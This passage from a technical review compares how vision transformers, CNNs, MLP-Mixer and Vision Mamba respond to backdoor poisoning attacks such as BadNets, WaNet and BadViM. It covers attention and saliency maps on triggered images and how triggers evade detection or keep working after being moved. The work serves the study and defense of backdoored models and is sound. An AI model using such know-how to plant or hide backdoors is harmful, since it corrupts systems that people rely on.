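The network computes the attention weights aᵢⱼ anew for each image Z, whereas it learns the weights wᵢⱼ in training and then applies the same values to every image. Subramanya and colleagues changed nothing else, so their modified network kept the CLS token, position codes and normalization of a ViT, all of which ResMLP omits.

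The last column of the table gives each drop on the logistic scale from the previous section, which allows for the ceiling effect.

| | With attention | With ResMLP mixing | Drop in points | Drop on logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| ASR, BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% | 14.6 | 0.62 |
| ASR, Hidden Trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% | 18.8 | 0.76 |
| ASR, WaNet | 27.4% | 20.4% | 7.0 | 0.39 |

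Without attention, ViT-Small is about as vulnerable to patch triggers as the two ResNets. If the differences between class pairs vary as much here as they did between ViT-Base and the ResNets, each drop has a standard error of about 6 points. The two patch results would then be distinguishable from noise, unlike the WaNet result.

Subramanya and colleagues suggest that fixed weights make it hard for one or a few tokens to dominate the features. The two sums show a possible reason. With fixed weights, pasting a trigger over cell j changes only the j-th term of the first mixing layer's sum. With attention, the weights must add up to 1, so a trigger that takes 94% of the weight leaves 6% for the rest of the picture. The trigger therefore suppresses the evidence for the correct class as well as adding its own signal.

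This is a hypothesis, and the experiment didn't measure how much attention the trigger received. Because the backbone was frozen, the hypothesis also requires that attention heads trained only on clean photographs already gave a small colored square far more weight than its size warrants, which would be slightly odd.

### Is the network without attention just weaker?

A network that classifies clean images less accurately may have poorer features of every kind, including those that respond to a trigger. The swap probably also made the network smaller. If the new layer is a single matrix over 197 tokens, it has 197², or about 39,000, weights, while the attention layer in a ViT-Small of standard width has 4 × 384², or about 590,000. Over 12 layers, the swap would remove about 6.6 million of roughly 22 million parameters.

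Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that small networks can be harder to backdoor. They used BadNets to attack ViTs of three sizes, which all had 12 attention blocks but differed in width and number of heads. Poisoning 1% of the data failed on ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small, so they raised the rate to 10%. All three networks use attention, so attention alone can't explain the failures.

Other results point the opposite way. *Backdoor Vectors*, a 2025 study of backdoors in merged models, found the large ViT-L/14 more robust than ViT-B/32 to triggers optimized by the attacker. The study attributes this partly to patch size, since it is hard to optimize a strong trigger smaller than 14×14 pixels. Model size and vulnerability therefore don't have a fixed relationship, and we can't infer from the 5.5 points of lost accuracy how much ASR should have fallen.

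Comparing the attacks is more informative, because a swap that simply made all features worse should have weakened all three by similar amounts. On the logistic scale, WaNet's drop (0.39) is close to the drop in clean accuracy (0.30), while the two patch attacks each fell by at least twice the drop in clean accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect if competition between tokens mainly helps patch triggers. However, the logistic scale is only a convenient choice, and WaNet started from a low ASR, where a few class pairs could change the result.

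Subramanya and colleagues don't report a direct control, which would be an equally weak attention network, such as a narrower ViT-Small or one whose training stopped at 72.7% accuracy. If that network's ASR on BadNets stayed near 69%, the weaker-network explanation would be wrong.

### Networks with some attention

They did attack three published designs that use attention to different degrees. **ResMLP** has none. **PatchConv** is a convolutional network that replaces the final average over positions with an attention block. **CaiT** is a deeper relative of the ViT, with extra attention layers at the end that gather information for the class decision. The results, in percent, were:

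| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden Trigger | WaNet | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-Small with ResMLP mixing | 72.7 | 54.4 | 37.4 | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| PatchConv | 82.1 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ViT-Small | 78.2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| CaiT | 82.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |

Average ASR rises with the amount of attention in the model, and clean accuracy doesn't explain the order well. CaiT and PatchConv are almost equally accurate, but their average ASRs are 20 points apart. ResNet-18 is 8 points less accurate than ResMLP but has an average ASR 15 points higher. The ASR gap between ResMLP and CaiT is large for patch triggers (42 points on BadNets and 58 on Hidden Trigger) but under 2 points on WaNet.

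PatchConv replaces a CNN's plain average with attention, but its average ASR is 40.0%, close to ResNet-50's 39.8%, and on BadNets it is 6 points lower. If triggers work by dominating a weighted average, this change should have made the CNN easier to attack. The convolutional trunk may have already spread or weakened the trigger's signal before it reaches the attention block. In that case, the attention that matters would be inside a transformer's trunk, where the trigger's token is still distinct. But PatchConv and ResNet-50 also have different trunks, so a more robust trunk in PatchConv could be offsetting added vulnerability from attention pooling.

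The table also shows that attention explains only part of the gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP. The modified ViT-Small and ResMLP both mix patches with fixed weights, yet the modified ViT-Small has twice ResMLP's ASR on BadNets, even though it is less accurate. Going from ViT-Small to ResMLP lowers BadNets ASR by 42 points, and removing attention accounts for only about 15 of them. The rest must come from other differences, such as the CLS token, normalization, network size or training details. ResMLP's 26% ASR is therefore a poor guide to how much a transformer would benefit from replacing attention, and the 13-point average drop from the swap is a better one.

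### Fixed weights don't always protect

MLP-Mixer is another classifier that mixes patches with weights that don't depend on the image. Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025), in *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, attacked it with a distributed trigger of their own, which they make from a matrix factorization of the image by swapping a chosen number of rows and columns. The attack aimed to have warplanes classified as speedboats:

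| Rows and columns swapped | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT | MLP-Mixer | VMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 46.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 74.8% | 83.8% | 54.0% | 40.0% | 49.2% |
| 150 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 40.0% |

MLP-Mixer's attack success rate is 8 to 14 points below the ViT's at the two weaker trigger settings and 2 points above it at the strongest. These numbers are rough, since the clean ViT's accuracy varies between 73.9% and 85.7% across the three rows even though trigger strength shouldn't affect it.

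MLP-Mixer does worse than the ViT or the ResNets when the trigger is local. On a set of audio recordings, Nagaonkar and colleagues measured a BadNets ASR of 94.5% for MLP-Mixer, 87.1% for the ViT and 61% to 73% for the ResNets. *BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) used the ratio between accuracy on clean and triggered images instead of ASR, so it counted any wrong answer, whether or not it was the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, BadNets did more damage by this measure to MLP-Mixer than to a ViT, a VMamba or the ResNets.

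These results conflict less with the swap than they may seem to, because mixing weights that are fixed at test time can still change during training. If the trigger always sits in the same corner, a network whose layers are all trained on poisoned images can learn a large weight for that corner. Subramanya and colleagues froze the mixing weights before the attack, so their network could not learn this. Fixed mixing may therefore protect a victim who trains only a new last layer but do little for one who trains the whole network.

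### Vision Mamba

State-space models mix patches in a third way. Vision Mamba (Vim) cuts the image into cells like a ViT, but it reads them one after another and keeps what it has read in a hidden state of fixed size. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, write the update for the i-th token xᵢ as

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ

Aᵢ acts as a forget gate that sets how much of the old state is kept, and Bᵢ sets how much of the new token is added. The network computes both from the input. After all N tokens, token i's remaining contribution to the state is Bᵢxᵢ multiplied by every later gate, Aᵢ₊₁ to A_N.

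Wu and Zhang argue that these gates make a patch trigger's signal fade. If the trigger fills the first of 196 cells and each gate keeps 99% of the state, 14% of the trigger's signal is left at the end. If each gate keeps 95%, less than 0.01% is left. But because the gates depend on the input, a network can learn to retain the state after a trigger. Vim also scans the image in both directions, so the first cell in one scan is the last in the other.

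Measurements on Vim don't support the washing-out argument. In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vim on ImageNet with ordinary BadNets poison and reached an ASR of 99.16%. The same attack reached 35.30% on MambaOut, a related design that lacks the state-space module and works more like a gated convolutional network.

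Comparing MambaOut-Tiny with Vim-Tiny is close to a second swap experiment. The weaker-network explanation fails here because MambaOut-Tiny is the more accurate model, at 83.5% against 78.7% for Vim-Tiny on the ImageNet subset that Wu and Zhang used. Lee and colleagues also found a larger Vim less vulnerable than a smaller one. However, the comparison is less controlled than the one in ViT-Small, because the two networks differ in more than one module and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them for different numbers of epochs.

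Lee and colleagues also designed a trigger that repeats in every cell of the image, and with this one the gap disappears. Wu and Zhang list ASRs of 97.9% on Vim, 98.3% on MambaOut and 99.2% on ResNet-18, so MambaOut resisted only the single patch. Vim and ViT-Small with attention both compute their mixing from the image and carry information across all of it, and both were easier to attack with a patch than their counterparts. Softmax may therefore not be essential. Vulnerability to a patch may depend instead on whether the network can adjust its mixing to each image and pass on one cell's content at full strength.

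Nagaonkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that VMamba, a state-space model that scans the image along several paths, was the least susceptible of the architectures they tested. On ImageNet, BadNets had an attack success rate of only 27% on Mamba-in-Mamba and 35% on EfficientVMamba, two related models, for the single task of making the model classify warplanes as speedboats. Attack success rates of 99% on one state-space model and about 30% on others mean either that the type of mixing doesn't alone determine how vulnerable a model is, or that the training set-ups differ too much to compare.

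*BadViM* is an attack tailored to these models, and it assumes the attacker controls the whole training process. The attacker adds a faint wave of each frequency to clean images, records which frequencies raise the model's error most, and builds a noise pattern from only those. The pattern covers the entire image, so every step of the scan feeds some of it into the hidden state. During training, an extra penalty pulls the final hidden state of triggered images towards the average state of the target class. ASR reached 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the ImageNet subset for Vim. It was just as high for ResNet-18, which has no such hidden state, so the result is little evidence of a weakness peculiar to Vim.

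PatchDrop, a test that removes cells of the image at random, affects the triggers very differently. It lowered the ASR of an ordinary BadNets patch on Vim from 99.16% to 38.79%, while the repeated trigger kept an ASR of 94.06% and *BadViM*'s noise pattern kept 99.12%. Reordering the cells also made little difference to the repeated trigger (93.14%) or the noise pattern (99.85%). Both have a piece in nearly every cell, and the pieces that remain are enough to activate the backdoor.

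### ConvNeXt and Swin

Two widely used designs separate attention from the other features of a transformer. ConvNeXt is a CNN that uses many of a transformer's design choices but mixes positions by convolution. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, so information needs several layers to cross the image.

Wu and colleagues also searched their ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG for units that respond to the trigger. They showed each network images, half of them poisoned, and measured what share of the images that most activated each unit were poisoned. Each layer's score was the highest share among its units. The scores of ConvNeXt and the ResNet were similarly stable across datasets and attacks, while VGG's varied widely. ConvNeXt's borrowed design choices apparently don't make it behave differently from other CNNs with residual connections.

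For Swin, the closest evidence comes from semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacked several networks on street scenes, all with the same type of output module. ASR on Swin-Tiny was comparable to ASR on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and slightly lower on ViT-Base and DeiT-Small. Neither attention within windows nor attention across the whole image gave the attacker a clear advantage over convolution. Segmentation may be a poor guide to classification, because the network has to keep local detail for every pixel and doesn't reduce the image to one vector that a trigger could dominate. Widening the windows of a single Swin classifier step by step, up to the full image, would show whether the reach of attention matters separately from its dependence on the input.

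## Attention and saliency maps on triggered images

The swap experiment did not settle whether a trigger dominates a transformer's attention. Saliency maps are a more direct way to examine this. They are heat maps laid over the image that highlight the regions that mattered most to the output by some measure. Triggered images are a good test of these maps because only the trigger differs from the clean image, so it must have caused the change of class.

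On triggered images, maps of transformers have often highlighted the trigger, while maps of some CNNs have missed it. However, researchers usually make the two kinds of map with different tools, so the difference may come from the tools rather than the networks.

### Attention rollout

The last layer's attention weights show which tokens the CLS token draws on, but by then every token contains information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average each layer's attention matrix over its heads and mix the result, A, equally with the identity matrix I. The identity stands for the residual connection, which carries each token forward unchanged:

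Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, with the last layer on the left. The CLS row of the product gives one number per grid cell, which makes a 14×14 map for ViT-Base.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: CLS, a trigger cell and a background cell. Each row shows how a token divides its attention (layer 2 needs only the CLS row):

| Layer and receiving token | To CLS | To trigger | To background |
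|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, background | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mixing with the identity turns these rows into (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The CLS row of the product is then:

- CLS: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.54
- Trigger: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.25
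- Background: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.21

In the last layer, the CLS token attends three times as strongly to the background token as to the trigger. Attention rollout still ranks the trigger higher because layer 1 had already mixed much of the trigger's content into the background token.

The rollout calculation ignores the value vectors and the small network that follows attention in each layer. If the trigger's value vector were zero, attention would move nothing out of the trigger cell, but the cell's score would still be 0.25. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for what happens to the hidden states.

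Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Abnar and Zuidema hold that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but that attention can still support meaningful interpretations. They checked their method, attention rollout, by blanking out one word at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. In a small language model that chose between singular and plural verbs, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these blank-out scores, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. In a sentiment classifier, where they compared rollout with input gradients instead, the correlation was only 0.13. The reliability of a rollout map evidently varies between models.

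Plain rollout also gives the same map for every class. Subramanya and colleagues therefore used a variant called GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the chosen class's score before averaging over heads. The resulting map emphasizes attention that matters more for that class.

### Grad-CAM

The usual tool for CNNs is *Grad-CAM* (2016), which works on the last convolutional feature map. Let Aᵏ be channel k of that map and f the score of the chosen class. Grad-CAM averages the gradient ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions to get a weight wₖ for each channel, then computes

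M = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse map, 7×7 for ResNet-50, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the image.

In a ResNet, the class score depends on the last feature map only through the channel averages, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position. Apart from a constant, the class score is exactly the sum of Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ over the 49 positions. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore breaks the score down exactly by position, but not by pixel, because each position receives information from a large part of the image.

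A saliency map of a triggered image does not show what the trigger changed. Suppose the target class trails the correct class by 2 points on the clean image, even though one position on the main object already adds 3 points to the target's score. If the trigger adds 1 point at each of four other positions, the target class wins by 2, but the brightest spot on the map is still on the object.

### ViT-Base and ResNet-50 under the Hidden Trigger attack

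Subramanya and colleagues drew maps for triggered images from the Hidden Trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training data. GradRollout on ViT-Base clearly marked the trigger. Grad-CAM's brightest region on ResNet-50 did not include it, even in examples where the attack had succeeded. They note that in one such example the trigger received some heat, but so did the main object, and the maximum was not on the trigger.

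They also measured the overlap between the trigger and a square of the same size placed over the map's brightest area. The score is the area the two squares share divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU). Two 30×30 squares placed at random in a 224×224 image would score between 0.01 and 0.02 on average. The last column divides each overlap by the network's attack success rate:

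| Network | Overlap (IoU) | Overlap ÷ ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 | 0.1 |

The division matters because Subramanya and colleagues always drew the map for the class that the model predicted. When an attack fails, that is usually the correct class, and a good map should then highlight the object. If their averages include failed attacks, networks that resisted the attack would score low for that reason alone. The last column estimates the overlap among successful attacks, assuming that failed attacks contribute none. On this estimate, the three networks with attention are about equal, and the CNNs are well below them. PatchConv's lower raw score may therefore reflect only its lower ASR.

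ResNet-50's coarser map explains little of its low overlap of 0.039. A square centered on the correct cell of its 7×7 map would typically be off by 8 pixels in each direction, which would still give an overlap of 0.37. On a 14×14 map, the error would be 4 pixels and the overlap 0.60.

The bright spot on ViT-Base is harder to interpret. With the backbone frozen, the attack would not change a plain rollout of a given triggered image. Only the gradients could change, because they pass back through the poisoned last layer. Either a ViT pretrained on clean photographs already attends strongly to a small colored square, or the gradients highlight the square even though attention to it is fairly ordinary. Comparing plain rollouts of the clean model on images with and without the trigger would distinguish between the two explanations.

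### Grad-CAM does find BadNets triggers

Two early defenses suggest that Grad-CAM can reveal triggers that a CNN saw in training. *SentiNet* (2018) detects localized attacks, including poisoned training data, and *Februus* (2019) uses Grad-CAM to find the trigger and remove it. In a test where the trigger worked only on some source classes, *Februus* cut ASR from 98.0% to 15.2%. However, *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) re-tested *Februus* and found that its success depended greatly on the layer and the brightness threshold.

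A study of map methods gives a closer comparison, since it includes ResNet-50. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, poisoned 36 CNNs in the manner of BadNets and drew a box around the region that each map highlighted. They then replaced the pixels in the box with those of the clean image. If the box covered the trigger, the network should return to the correct class. These are the percentages of images that did so with Grad-CAM, for networks with one target class:

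| Trigger | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, corner | 100 | 63 | 49 |
| 40 pixels, corner | 100 | 13 | 63 |
| 60 pixels, corner | 92 | 24 | 57 |
| 20 pixels, random place | 97 | 51 | 44 |
| 40 pixels, random place | 91 | 58 | 61 |
| 60 pixels, random place | 47 | 22 | 40 |

ResNet-50 has the best results here, but it had the worst overlap under the Hidden Trigger attack, where VGG16 did better than either ResNet. The order of the CNNs has reversed, so whether Grad-CAM finds a trigger must depend on more than the architecture.

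Lin and colleagues trained their networks on images containing the trigger, and they describe ordinary backpropagation rather than training only the last layer. A network trained this way can develop channels that respond only to the trigger, unlike a frozen network, and these channels would give Grad-CAM a clear peak.

Their test was also more lenient. For the 20-pixel corner trigger on ResNet-50, the IoU between box and trigger was only 0.16. A box with this score that contains the whole trigger covers 2,500 pixels, about 50 on each side. Subramanya and colleagues allowed a square no larger than the trigger. This may explain some of the gap between the two studies, although a larger box would still miss the trigger if the map peaked on the far side of the image.

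Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, raise a more basic objection to Lin and colleagues' benchmark. They argue that it doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. Lin and colleagues' own results give this objection some support, since in one AlexNet example a few trigger pixels left over after a nearly perfect detection still caused the error. A low recovery rate may therefore mean that the map missed a small part of the trigger, rather than that it highlighted a different region.

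### One tool for both architectures

Subramanya and colleagues also tried two other saliency map methods, Score-CAM and FullGrad, on ResNet-18. Neither located the trigger well enough for blocking the highlighted area to lower the ASR. They attributed this to the architecture rather than the method. But they ran none of these methods on a ViT, so their comparison still changes both the method and the network.

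The best evidence on how much the tool matters comes from networks without backdoors. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They deleted pixels in order of brightness on the map and measured how quickly the model lost confidence. A lower score means a more faithful map. Rollout on a small ViT scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on two CNNs and on Swin.

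Swin's result was further from the ViT's than would be expected if transformers were inherently easier to interpret. Jia and colleagues attribute this result to Swin's final feature map, which is spatial like a CNN's and therefore suits Grad-CAM, but was only 2×2 in their experiments.

They then applied a single tool, RISE, to all four networks. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records how the output changes, without using the network's internals. Scores dropped to about 0.1 for every network, and most of the gap disappeared. When they blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the original scores reversed.

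These results don't carry over directly to triggers, since a wafer defect isn't a planted pattern and a deletion test doesn't measure overlap. But they show that the choice of tool alone can produce a gap as large as the one between rollout and Grad-CAM. A similar test for backdoors would use RISE, or a sliding gray square, on triggered images with a ViT and a ResNet trained in full on the same poisoned data. If both maps highlighted the trigger, the contrast that Subramanya and colleagues saw would be due to Grad-CAM and their training set-up.

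### What a bright cell means in a transformer

To learn whether poisoning itself redirects attention, one has to compare many backdoored transformers with many clean ones. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, did this with 600 ViTs trained on MNIST and 600 on CIFAR-10, half of them backdoored. Unlike ViT-Base in the frozen-backbone experiment, these models could learn new attention patterns from the poison. Lyu and colleagues called a head "hijacked" if, on enough triggered images, more than a set share of all tokens gave their highest attention weight to the trigger's token. Each model had 96 heads:

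| | MNIST, backdoored | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, backdoored | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a hijacked head | 96.3% | 64.3% | 99.3% | 17.7% |
| Mean number of such heads | 21.8 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 0.24 |

Training on poisoned data creates attention heads that attend to the trigger, mostly in the deeper layers. But many clean models also had such heads, although they had never learned to associate the trigger with a class. If half of all models are backdoored, a model with at least one such head has a 60% chance of being backdoored on MNIST and an 85% chance on CIFAR-10. Lyu and colleagues' detector reached 97% and 99% accuracy because it checks attention only after searching for small patterns that push most images into one wrong class.

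Some bright cells in attention maps are unrelated to any trigger. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large transformers produce a few tokens whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens made up about 2% of the total in the model they studied most closely. They appear mainly in plain background areas and show up as sharp peaks in attention maps.

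The main problem in reading a map is that a peak at one of these tokens indicates little about the pixels beneath it. A simple classifier could recover a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8% from the long ones. For recognizing aircraft models, however, a single long token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network discards what was in the background cell and reuses its token to store information about the whole image.

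Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, to the input made these high-norm tokens disappear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining the model.

Long tokens also appear in smaller models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in the small version of DeiT3 and the base version of OpenCLIP. They also found cells with very high attention whose tokens were of normal length, so checking for long tokens won't catch every misleading peak. A map of a triggered image therefore needs to be compared with a map of the same image without the trigger, because a peak that appears in both wasn't caused by the trigger.

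Even an attention peak that appears only with the trigger does not show that the attention affects the output. Lyu and colleagues switched off the hijacked heads in their backdoored ViTs, and ASR fell by 55 points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points. Much of the backdoor's effect in these models evidently depends on those heads. However, ASR had been above 95%, so roughly 30% to 40% of triggered images still fooled the models, and the trigger must also have affected the output by other routes.

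### Triggers that leave little trace on the map

Yuan and colleagues averaged the attention maps of all layers in DeiT-Tiny and compared several triggers on an example image. A white square that exactly filled one grid cell clearly raised the attention on that cell. A square that straddled cells hardly changed the map, and neither did a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image. They conclude that self-attention makes transformers more sensitive to grid-aligned triggers.

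The success rates differ much less than the maps do. Placing the 16-pixel square across four cells instead of one lowered DeiT-Tiny's ASR only from 96.3% to 91.1%, and the blended picture at α = 0.04 had a similar ASR. A backdoor can therefore succeed more than 90% of the time without a visible peak in the average attention.

Averaging attention across heads may hide some of the effect. DeiT-Tiny has 36 heads. If one puts 90% of its attention on the trigger and the other 35 spread theirs evenly over the 196 cells, the trigger's cell has 3.0% of the average attention, about six times its even share of 0.5%. If the same 90% is split evenly among four cells, each has 1.1%, about twice its even share. The head attends to the trigger just as strongly in both cases, but the second map looks nearly flat. Maps of single heads, or the summed attention on all the cells that the trigger touches, would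 give a fairer comparison.

A trigger that covers the whole image has no specific location for a map to identify. Yang and colleagues score maps by recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that fall in the brightest k% of the map. When every pixel belongs to the trigger, recall is always k%, so a random map scores as well as a faithful one. Their other measure still works. They replace the pixels that are brightest in the map with those of the clean image and check whether the model returns to the correct class. This can reveal that some parts of a distributed trigger matter more than others, but it requires the clean image, which a defender who receives only the triggered one doesn't have. A flat attention map is therefore not evidence that an image is free of a blended or warped trigger.

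## Moving the trigger away from its trained position

A white square that straddles four grid cells barely shows up on DeiT-Tiny's attention map, but the network still learns it. A harder test is to train with the trigger in one place and then move it. Based on architecture alone, a CNN's backdoor should still work after most moves, and a transformer's should work better after moves by whole cells than after moves by part of a cell. In the largest experiment on this, backdoors in a transformer still worked after the trigger was moved and backdoors in CNNs did not, but the transformer and CNN tests differed in much more than architecture.

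### Squares that straddle the grid

Yuan and colleagues trained each network twice, once with the 16-pixel square aligned to the grid at (0,0) and once with it straddling four cells at (8,8). They tested each network with the trigger where it had been in training. The results, in percent, were:

| Network | ASR, aligned | ASR, straddling | Clean accuracy, aligned | Clean accuracy, straddling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
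| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 96.3 | 91.1 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 96.3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |

Misalignment lowered attack success on both DeiTs and raised it by less than one point on the ResNets. On DeiT-Tiny, the share of triggered images that failed to fool the model more than doubled, from 3.7% to 8.9%. Its clean accuracy also fell by 3 points, so the cause may be a worse run rather than misalignment. Moving the square to (8,8) also takes it away from the image border. A third run at (16,16) would have separated that change from misalignment.

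Adversarial patches, which an attacker computes to fool a network that has no backdoor, provide similar evidence. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that a patch filling one cell fooled DeiT-Small on 61.5% of images, while a patch of the same size at a random place fooled it on 47.9%. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compared patches aligned with the grid to patches centered on a grid intersection. Aligned patches raised the loss of an ordinary DeiT-Small much more, although both kinds reduced its accuracy to 0%. A DeiT-Small trained to resist adversarial changes did not behave this way, so sensitivity to the grid depends partly on training.

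The grid may also explain why *Backdoor Vectors* found ViT-L/14 more robust than ViT-B/32. With an optimized 22-pixel trigger and ImageNet images, merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones gave an ASR of 84% for ViT-B/32 and 0.3% for ViT-L/14. The trigger fits inside one 32-pixel cell but must span at least four 14-pixel cells, and *Backdoor Vectors* suggests this is probably the main reason for the difference. The evidence is thin because ViT-L/14 is also a much larger model. A ConvNeXt, which has no attention between cells, had an ASR of 4% in the same test.

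### Whole cells and single pixels

Gu, Tresp and Qin also moved their patches after computing them. They had trained DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe, and likewise DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-18, so their comparison is unusually clean. These are the percentages of images that the moved patch still fooled, for shifts along one axis:

| Shift | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Tiny | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
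|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 16 pixels (one cell) | 0.5 | 29.2 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| 32 pixels (two cells) | 0.6 | 18.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

On the DeiTs, a patch keeps far more of its effect when moved by a whole cell than when moved by one pixel, as one would expect if the network processes the trigger cell by cell. Even a whole-cell move removes most of the effect, however. In its original position, a single patch fooled DeiT-Tiny on 63.3% of images.

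The ResNets' results are more surprising, because a shift of 32 pixels, their total stride, should leave the filters' response to most patches unchanged, yet the attack almost never worked after the shift. The attacker fits an adversarial patch to one image, and a ResNet's filters mix the patch with whatever surrounds it. A backdoor trigger has to work on many images during training, so it should depend less on its surroundings and may still work after moves that make an adversarial patch fail.

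### One trained position, every test position

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, ran the displacement test on actual backdoors. They trained each network with the trigger in one place, tested it with the trigger in every place, and averaged the attack success rates:

average = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) / n

They call a backdoor's ability to work away from its trained position the Trigger Radiating Effect.

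Their small CNN had three convolutional and two dense layers and was trained on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. The trigger was a 3×3 random pattern that either replaced the pixels beneath it or was added faintly to them. It sat in the top-left corner or the center during training, then moved one pixel at a time through all 900 possible positions during testing. For all four combinations of trigger type and training position, the average ASR was around 10%, about what a network that ignored the trigger would score if images from the target class were included in the calculation.

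Their transformer was a pretrained ViT, fine-tuned on ImageNet with a 16×16 trigger that moved through the 196 grid cells. After training with the trigger in the center, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.3% for a trigger that replaced the pixels and 79.8% for a faint one added to them. The added trigger worked in more places when it was stronger, as measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). When the norm rose from 0.5 to 4, the average ASR rose from 67.0% to 98.9%.

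The transformer's backdoor did not work equally well everywhere. Centrally trained triggers were much less effective in the four corner cells. A faint trigger trained in the top-left corner worked well only in its own row and column. Training with the faint trigger alternately in two places raised the average by about 10 points for three pairs of cells away from the corners. Using two opposite corners instead gave 68.8%, which is lower than for the center alone. (Liu and colleagues went on to build an attack on these findings.)

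The way a ViT forms its tokens may explain most of this. A trigger that replaces cell j produces the token

z_j = E t + e_j

where t is the trigger's pixels, E is the matrix that turns pixels into a token, and e_j is the position code of the cell. Moving the trigger from cell i to cell j therefore changes its token only by e_j − e_i. If the two codes are similar, or if E t is large compared with their difference, the later layers receive almost the same token as in training. A stronger trigger makes E t larger and leaves the codes alone, which fits the rise from 67.0% to 98.9%.

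The cross-shaped pattern fits this explanation too, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a ViT learns similar position codes for nearby cells and for cells in the same row or column. The explanation is an inference from the architecture, and Liu and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to self-attention. Swapping the position codes of two cells in a backdoored ViT without changing the pixels would be an easy way to test the explanation.

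*Backdoor Vectors* provides some indirect support for transfer between positions. Adding the weight changes from one backdoor to a model with a second backdoor made the second considerably stronger, even when the two triggers were in different corners. The paper tested this only on ViTs, so it doesn't show how CNNs compare.

### Why a CNN can depend on position

The result for the small CNN seems odd, because convolution is translation-equivariant. If T shifts an image and f is a convolutional layer, then

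f(T x) = T f(x)

so shifting the input shifts the feature map by the same amount. Invariance is the stronger property that f(T x) = f(x), where the output doesn't change at all. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, point out that people often confuse the two. Pooling and strides also weaken equivariance, since they keep only some positions.

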